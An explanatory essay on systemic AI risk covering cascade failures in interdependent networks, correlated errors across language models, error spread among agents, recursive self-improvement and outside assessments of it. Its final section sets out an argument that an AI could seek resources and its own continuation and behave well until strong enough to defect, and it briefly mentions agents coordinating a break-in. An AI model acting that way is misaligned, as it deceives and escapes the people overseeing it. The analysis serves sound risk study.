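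The fault was an ordinary programming error. An AI developer that updates a widely used model also reaches many organisations at once through a channel they trust, and attackers can exploit such a channel, as they did in the SolarWinds compromise. A faulty model might be easier to repair, because a developer that runs it on its own servers can restore the old version without needing access to customers' computers. The chatbot outages of 3 September 2026 ended within hours. But a faulty model might be harder to detect, because slightly worse advice could go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a crashed computer is obvious.

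### Two networks that need each other

Delta's trouble spread within one company. A failure can also pass back and forth between two networks, as when power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity. AI could create a similar loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of AI that controls the water supply used to cool the data centres it runs on.

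Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how two networks that depend on each other break down. Their model has two very large networks of nodes, which could represent power stations and computers. Random links join the nodes within each network, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network. A shock destroys some nodes at random. After that, a node works only if it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner still works.

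If each node has four links on average and a shock destroys 30% of the power stations, some of the remaining 70% lose their links to the main cluster, and the working share of the power network falls to about 65%. The computers that depend on the failed stations then stop, which cuts off more computers and leaves 59% of them working. Losing those computers shuts down more power stations, leaving 57%, and the process settles at about 56%.

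The final share P satisfies

P = p × (1 − exp(−kP))²

where p is the share of nodes that survive the shock and k is the average number of links. The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. It appears squared because the node and its partner each need such a link. For a single network, which has no partners, the square disappears.

Solving both equations for k = 4 gives these results:

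| Share destroyed by the shock | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as p falls and vanishes when p reaches 1/k, or 0.25. The pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k, or about 0.61. (The abstract prints the constant as 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.) Just before the collapse, 1.2564/k of the nodes still work, or 31% in this example, and just after it none do. An operator who judged the danger by the damage so far would get little warning. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later work, also describes gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in dependent ones.

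Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random damage. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs have the opposite effect when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner and fail along with it. The model pairs nodes at random, whereas an engineer could avoid much of this problem by giving the most important substations the most reliable communications.

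The model also leaves out repairs. Near the threshold, a cascade takes many rounds, so people in a slow system could have time to cut a connection or start a generator. Chance also partly determines the outcome near the threshold. In simulations with 128,000 nodes and a shock slightly larger than the critical one, some networks survived and others fell apart completely.

### What real power grids do differently

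Several of the model's assumptions fail for real grids. Engineers build lines between nearby places, whereas the model links places at random. Many control centres have batteries, so a power cut doesn't stop them immediately. A town with its own power station may keep its lights on after being cut off from the main grid, but the model counts it as failed. When a line breaks, its electricity shifts to other lines and can overload a line hundreds of miles away, so failures can skip the neighbours that would fail first in a simple network model.

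*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) tested how much this matters with a model of the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of 2.42 links per node. The formula of Buldyrev and colleagues predicts that a pair of random networks that sparse would collapse without any shock, but the real Polish grid works.

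Korkali and colleagues connected the grid to a simulated communication network, removed 5% of the nodes at random and compared three designs. In the first, communications always ran on batteries. In the second, communication equipment could fail where the local power failed. Adding connections made the grid more robust in both designs, because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand before those lines failed. In the third design, power equipment shut down as soon as its communications failed, and adding connections made the grid less robust.

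They call the harmful design extreme and contrary to industry standards. But the control room in the earlier example came close to that design after the company sold its control desks and stopped training people to balance the network by hand. Whether a connection protects or endangers a grid depends largely on whether the grid can still run without it.

However, with no communication network attached, the Polish grid was more fragile in simulations with realistic electricity flows than in a simple model of contagion. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, had already found only a mild correlation between measures based on a network's shape and the size of simulated blackouts. The 39% threshold therefore shows how dependence can make a collapse sudden, but not how much damage a particular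 country's grid could survive.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that connections in a power system can spread a failure but also help restore power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The failure spread across the peninsula within seconds. Automatic equipment cut the lines to France, and this kept almost all of the French grid running. Operators then restored power using the connections with France and Morocco, along with hydroelectric stations that can start without outside electricity. The Spanish transmission network was running again in under 16 hours.

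### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A company worried that its AI model may be faulty can buy a second one from another developer. This works best if the two models are wrong at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared errors by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

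In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing.

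Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A trick question can lead models to the same wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. As models improve, such questions probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors, which could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much models share errors after correcting for wrong answers that tempt any model. The study gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, questions from ten tests and had each model answer five times. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly a question's wrong options attract any model. After this correction, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance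 and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Both groups still shared more errors than expected by chance, but the excess was 48% smaller for the most different pairs.

Tieman and Markou measured similarity between models with a compression program, which shrinks a file by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers to ordinary open-ended prompts shrink more together than separately, the models share patterns. This measure was only weakly related to shared errors. Pairs whose answers were very similar in meaning shared errors about as often as pairs whose answers were dissimilar. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

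How much a shared error costs depends on how people combine the answers. If they average n estimates whose errors have correlation r, they gain as much as from this many independent estimates:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that level, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise this above 1.7. When the same model was asked repeatedly, the correlation rose to 0.906, which lowers the limit to 1.1.

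Voting has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often chose a different one. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote also counted the weakest model equally with the strongest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved results, but by less than half as much as would have been possible if their errors had been independent.

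In a more worrying example from medicine, seven AI systems all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray in the *ClinEdge* benchmark (2026). On nine of eleven multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark collects difficult cases on which leading systems fail, so it can't measure how often a second AI opinion would help an ordinary patient.

Measurements like these can change a great deal with the method. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on 41 questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, most of the models failed together on 47% under the original grading and 14% under a revised grading. Failures were still more correlated than chance would produce, but the size of the effect was uncertain.

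Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, but this is poor evidence that the models reason alike. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Two people who ignored the questions and wrote down unrelated numbers near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

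Models' errors overlap little on some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages with a major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation, and none had one in all four. The study checked translations that stood out as unusual, which makes isolated errors easier to find than shared ones. Still, low overlap is plausible in translation because there are many ways to mistranslate a passage, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers.

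People share mistakes too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, students separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have by chance. The human judgement that AI replaces was therefore never fully independent. But a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, which a thousand clerks are unlikely to do.

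### How errors pass from one AI agent to another

Models can share a mistake without communicating. When AI agents exchange work, one agent can also build on another's mistake. Suppose one agent summarises an engineering manual, a second plans repairs from the summary, and a third orders the parts. If the summary gives the wrong pressure limit, the planner may do its job perfectly and still produce a dangerous plan. The summary may also omit the doubts and exceptions that would have made a human reader check.

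Whether the error keeps spreading depends on how many agents receive it and how often someone catches it. If each agent that accepts a false statement passes it to m others, and checks catch a share d of the errors, each error leads on average to

R = m × (1 − d)

new ones. If m is 2 and checks catch 60% of errors, R is 0.8 and the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R), or five, errors, including the original. If checks catch only 40%, R is 1.2, and the error can keep spreading until it runs out of agents. A modest change in the quality of checking can therefore decide whether a mistake stays small.

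Using one AI to check another lowers R only if the checker detects the error. Kim and colleagues tested this by having one model mark other models' answers. It scored models less accurate than itself too highly, most clearly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. In *ClinEdge*, none of the systems expressed uncertainty on the cases they got wrong, so an agent that received their answers would have had no warning of the errors.

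*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, gives an imaginary example of how this might happen in an electricity company. An AI assistant draws on manuals, maintenance records and advice from suppliers. Someone corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks reasonable. An operator under pressure accepts it, while other programs reuse the same false information. An outdated manual could start the same sequence without an attacker.

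Errors can also spread through training. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so biases could build up from one generation to the next. This would happen over months or years, so people would have more time to notice the problem than if it spread through a chain of live messages. But carefully selected AI-written text has helped developers build better models, so reuse doesn't always degrade them.

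Failures could also spread from AI to people. Spiro examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. After allowing for people's tendency to move towards the correct answer anyway, he found no clear sign that they had moved towards the AI forecasts. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. A hurried employee with no knowledge of the subject might be more likely to copy an AI's answer.

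Several ordinary precautions reduce R. An agent that needs a pressure limit can read the original manual instead of the summary. A sensor on the pipe can reveal a wrong figure, and its readings don't depend on any model's training. A rule that no agent may open a valve without a person's approval stops an error before it does physical damage. Kolt and colleagues expect AI in closed settings, with few connections to other systems, to pose less severe risks. But isolation can also keep corrections from spreading. In a connected group, one agent that discovers that the pressure limit is wrong can alert all the others within seconds. Using messages to coordinate an attack, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, is a different problem from passing on a mistake.

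### Evidence from critical infrastructure

Thapa and colleagues considered 250 sources from 2015 to January 2026 and kept 226. They sorted these by topic, placing some under more than one. New abilities for attackers and defenders were covered by 157 sources, while only 23 covered the spread of failures between systems. They say the evidence on spread is comparatively sparse because such cascades are hard to observe.

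Thapa and colleagues identify four ways in which AI could make failures spread. Software can link systems that have no physical connection. Automated decisions can happen too fast for the people supervising them to respond. One compromised model can affect every operator that uses it. Protective systems can also make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another. The argument about speed is weaker for electricity than for water or transport. The paper contrasts fast AI failures with physical ones that take hours to spread, but the Iberian grid collapsed in seconds.

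Thapa and colleagues warn against treating the number of sources as a measure of risk. A subject may have few papers because the event is rare, because companies keep their failures private, or because researchers can't safely experiment on a working grid. The review doesn't estimate how many power or water companies rely on the same AI model, how often an AI fault has spread from one service to another, or how much damage such a fault would cause.

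Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators keep a list of every AI component and its supplier, limit what each system may do, and prepare ways to isolate a faulty model, restore an earlier version or work by hand. The list would help a company discover that its main system and its backup use the same model. But they caution that knowing where a model came from doesn't prove that it behaves safely.

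They also want companies to judge AI safeguards by how long it takes to contain a fault after it starts, including the minutes operators spend deciding whether to believe an alarm and finding someone with the authority to act. A program that detects a fault in one second is little help if the person who can disconnect the system takes an hour to answer the phone.

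## What self-improvement adds to the danger

Thapa and colleagues recommend keeping a list of AI components, but the list goes out of date whenever a supplier replaces a component. If AI speeds up AI development, suppliers will replace components more often, and the new versions may differ more from the ones operators know.

"Self-improving AI" can mean a system that rewrites itself while in use, or AI that helps a developer build the next system. Developers have the second kind in late 2026, but a system that thoroughly rewrites itself while a hospital or a bank is using it is still mostly an idea.

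### Rewriting itself and building a successor

A language model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A chatbot that adjusted its own weights every night after reading the day's conversations would be rewriting itself. In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Zittrain described systems that change their weights in response to information from other systems as a future possibility. Deployed systems can already change in smaller ways. An AI agent can improve its work without changing its weights by saving notes, writing itself a new tool or revising the instructions it gives to other agents.

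Leading developers already routinely use AI to help build its successors. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system is given the data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

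Recursive self-improvement has begun in the broad sense that AI does work that produces better AI, but people still direct that work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes research far more efficient while people choose its direction, or AI takes over the whole process. Anthropic places itself on the second path. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, which has not happened.

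A developer has to release a successor before anyone can use it, so people have a chance to test it first. If a system rewrote itself while in use, people would not have that chance before each change took effect, so its operators would have to test it continually or limit how far it could change.

### How change weakens the precautions around a system

A safety assessment applies to the version that the assessors examined. Suppose a hospital takes V weeks to check each new version of a model, starts on the day of release, and uses the new version in the meantime. If a version arrives every D weeks, the hospital has a finished assessment of the version in use for this share of the time:

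1 − V/D

If a check takes six weeks and a new version arrives every twelve, the hospital has a current assessment half the time. If versions arrive every eight weeks, it has one a quarter of the time, and if they arrive every six, it never has one.

Outside assessors already face this problem. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. In the sixteen weeks between those dates, Anthropic finished training at least two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR's review did not cover them.

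An assessment of one version of an AI is still partly useful for the next if the two are similar. But Zittrain pointed out that after a few generations, an AI's descendants might be quite different, partly because developers could ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better".

A single change can also reach every service that uses the model, as the faulty CrowdStrike update reached millions of computers at once. Self-improvement makes such faults harder to recognise because a new model is supposed to behave differently. An operator who sees it recommend an unfamiliar switching plan can't immediately tell whether the plan is a mistake or an improvement.

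Restoring the previous version may not help if that version inherited the same flaw from an older model through its training. The operator would have to go back to a version from before the flaw appeared, if the developer still offered one.

Finally, change may come too fast for people and institutions to react. In a paper described by InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others warn that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, leaving governments little time to intervene. The harms they list include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

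Improvement can also make a system safer. A better model may give fewer wrong pressure limits, and AI can help people test AI. Whether the danger grows therefore depends on whether checking AI speeds up as much as building it. One discouraging sign is that, according to The Next Web, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

### A model of the feedback loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, restated Good's argument as a question about returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Later researchers express the answer as a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). Software capability here means how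 much useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do.

Software capability S grows in proportion to Eʳ, where E is cumulative effort. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

Now suppose AI supplies all the effort and the number of chips stays the same. After each doubling of S, the AI does research twice as fast. The next doubling then takes

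2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the last one. For r = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so each doubling is about 11% quicker than the one before. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each takes about 35% longer. If r is exactly 1, the pace never changes.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
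|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 months | 14.5 months | 53 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 months | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 months | 0.04 months | 3.3 months |

Taken literally, r = 1.2 would fit infinitely many doublings into about nine months, so r can't stay above 1 for ever. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how a spurt could end. Software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once more. AI might also improve some parts of the training process quickly while the parts it can't improve hold back the rest.

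### How large r might be

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. This range includes both a loop that slows down and one that accelerates sharply.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from two growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The result depends heavily on the rates they use. They cite one estimate that the whole process of building a model becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, which would give r = 1.1 if effort still triples, and another of ten times, which would give 2.1. A lower estimate, 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training the largest models, would give 0.8.

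Even r above 1 isn't enough today, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two further quantities:

r × a × b > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Here a is roughly the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra point on the index, and b is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They take r as 1 and b as 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if a is above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point makes research at least about 15% more productive.

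Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a period in which Anthropic's models rose 16 points. Engineers at the company reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point, which is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

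The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, concluding in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The arithmetic of Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong. The answer could depend heavily on how far one believes the gains that engineers report. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true figure for those 16 points were 1.4, the gain would be about 2% a point, and the loop would need to be about seven times stronger.

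### Whether limited computing power breaks the loop

The r model assumes that more capable software does proportionally more research on the same chips. Sceptics doubt this because researchers need computing power to test their ideas by training models. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and similar work, and only 10% on the final training of models. A million automated researchers sharing one laboratory's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

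Some improvements may also help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that efficiency had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which the computing power available for training limits how much better algorithms can help. Once the developer reaches that limit, further improvements to the algorithms add nothing until it buys more chips.

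Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that better researchers can learn more from smaller experiments, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. A developer whose models bring in more money can also buy more chips, though this is slower than copying software. Local opposition can also block data centres, and it stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

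In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used AI companies' past spending to test whether researchers could readily replace computing power. They could in one version of the analysis, but not in another that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models. The data therefore don't settle the dispute. The dispute may matter most after AI has taken over nearly all the research, a situation nobody has yet been able to observe.

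### What companies and outsiders measured in 2026

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to InfoCom, the figure was for August, up from 1% in March, and people supervised only the general direction of this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also has a commercial interest in a high figure, since it sells Claude and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

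Leading 26% of the work does not mean producing 26% of the progress. Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here, s is the share of the job that becomes faster and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps people with the rest.

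The same law applies to code. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't make their research eight times faster, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only twice as fast.

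Estimates from staff surveys are larger. In informal polls on the office messaging service Slack, employees estimated that Anthropic's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff answered quickly and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case.

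Anthropic's public estimates were more cautious than its employees' answers. In its August risk report, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic did not find that AI had produced a sustained doubling of the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the company's estimate there was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

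The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI.

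Those figures don't necessarily contradict the system card. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index favours tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look faster.

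Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and uses their models for free. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the economic model, works at METR, so the two sources are not fully independent.

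METR's finding weakens Naam's argument, made in September, that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up. METR's estimate relies partly on newer models that Anthropic had not released. Naam's other arguments are less affected. A developer can work at twice its old pace while each further improvement becomes harder to find, in which case the loop will not sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) mathematically separates the pace of progress from whether it sustains itself, using a reproduction number for improvements similar to the one for errors passing between AI agents. If the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation to the next. This can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid while the number stays below 1.

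METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, which changed several times during the assessment. Forecasters responded strongly anyway. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz describes several who now expect AI to automate research sooner, but he warns that some treat an early date as the most likely outcome when it is only possible.

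### Thorstad's case against the singularity

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines the strongest version of the argument, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which he doesn't find in Chalmers or in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He also gives four reasons to expect slower growth: good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back the whole, physical limits eventually stop any technology, and more computing power does not bring a proportional gain in intelligence.

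His evidence on ideas comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculated that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density every two years as it had in the early 1970s.

A defender of the feedback loop can accept this figure and still reject Thorstad's conclusion. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about twenty times. That gives an r of around 5, far above the threshold of 1. Each doubling did become harder, but if better chips had done all the research on chips, research capacity would have grown faster than the difficulty. The comparison is rough because it uses the number of researchers at two dates and leaves out the large sums spent on factories.

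Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to answer, because making chips denser isn't the same as making machines smarter. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly similar number of rating points, so steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar relationship, in which multiplying computing power by a given factor adds a fixed number of points to the capabilities index. But a few extra points could mean little, or they could separate a model that can't run an experiment from one that can. Their model accounts for this by including how much more research gets done per point, which nobody has measured well.

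An older dispute is about whether "intelligence" is one thing that can increase. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered that human brains work in many settings that evolution never prepared them for, including the Moon. This shows that abilities can be very broad, but not how quickly an AI could broaden its own.

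The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a more recent comparison with mathematics, which Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 Patel was crediting AI with solving one of the field's most famous problems. He expects AI to make similar progress in AI research, because it also rewards persistence. However, a mathematician can often check a proof with a computer program, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, and perhaps to remain weak at others.

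Thorstad mentions physical limits, which show that growth must end but not where it will end. A limit protects people only if AI reaches it before becoming dangerous.

### Whether the danger needs an explosion

The six-step claim requires only that a system people rely on changes faster than they can check it, so Thorstad's argument against machines far beyond human intelligence doesn't refute it. In the earlier table, r = 0.7 describes a loop in which each doubling takes longer than the last. Yet the first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take only about ten months. At the historical rate of tripling each year, the same improvement would take just over three years. An inspector who normally has three years to learn about a new technology would have ten months, even without an intelligence explosion.

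Even at a steady growth rate, AI capability can advance faster than a slow institution can respond. If capability doubles every D months and a regulator takes T months to bring a rule into effect, capability will have doubled T/D times by then. If capability triples each year, a rule that takes two years will apply to software nine times as capable as when work on the rule began. If progress were twice as fast, the software would be 81 times as capable, and the regulator could fall hopelessly behind even if progress never accelerated again.

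A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues by contrast that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but nobody experiences a "wealth explosion". How fast growth is compared with the time people need to respond therefore matters more than whether it is exponential. Smith similarly doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about, since he expects AI to exceed people in most respects even without one.

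The remedy proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits this weaker version of the claim. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. KSL quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells chips to AI developers. Anthropic has one too, because a slowdown that bound everyone would also stop rivals from overtaking it.

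Hinton, Pachocki, Clark and their colleagues would go further and consider limits on how fast capabilities may grow. They also want developers to report how much of their research AI does. Governments could then track that share before the effects appeared in hospitals or power stations, although the 26% figure shows how much such estimates depend on who does the rating.

Fast progress inside a laboratory does not necessarily affect the services outside it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly. An electricity company that runs AI on its own machines could keep a version it has tested for years and ignore newer ones. The company would then know its system well, but attackers might too, because they could use the newest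 models to look for flaws in it.

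## How an AI system could turn against the people who rely on it

An electricity company that keeps one tested version of its AI for years will learn a lot about how that version behaves, but it may learn much less about why. A system can give good advice because it aims at what the company wants, or because good advice serves some other aim for now. In the second case, the system could turn against the company without any attacker, software fault or update.

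The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. The system pursues aims over time, making plans and revising them, instead of answering one question and stopping.
2. Those aims differ from the ones people meant it to have.
3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any aim, so the system seeks both, and people who could take them away are in its way.
4. Open conflict pays only once the system is strong enough to win, so it behaves well until then.

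Sienicki and Sienicki add that, whatever its aims, an AI could cause a catastrophe by itself only if it had enough capability, access to things that matter, the ability to keep going, some skill at strategy, and weak safeguards around it.

### Aims that last, and aims that go astray

Much AI has no aims in the sense the argument requires. A translation program stops once it has translated the sentence, and it doesn't need a plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that even very advanced AI could work this way, as a large collection of services that each do a bounded job. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) limits his version of the argument to systems that plan, act on their plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect them.

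Developers have a commercial incentive to build such systems. Customers save more time by handing over a whole job than by approving every step, so developers train agents to work for hours or days and to keep trying when an approach fails. Giving an agent a bounded task also limits it less than one might expect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 each had one well-defined task.

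The second premise rests on how training works. Developers reward good results, and this strengthens whatever produced them, including an aim that only happened to match the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right. It could still jump and dodge, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to get the coin.

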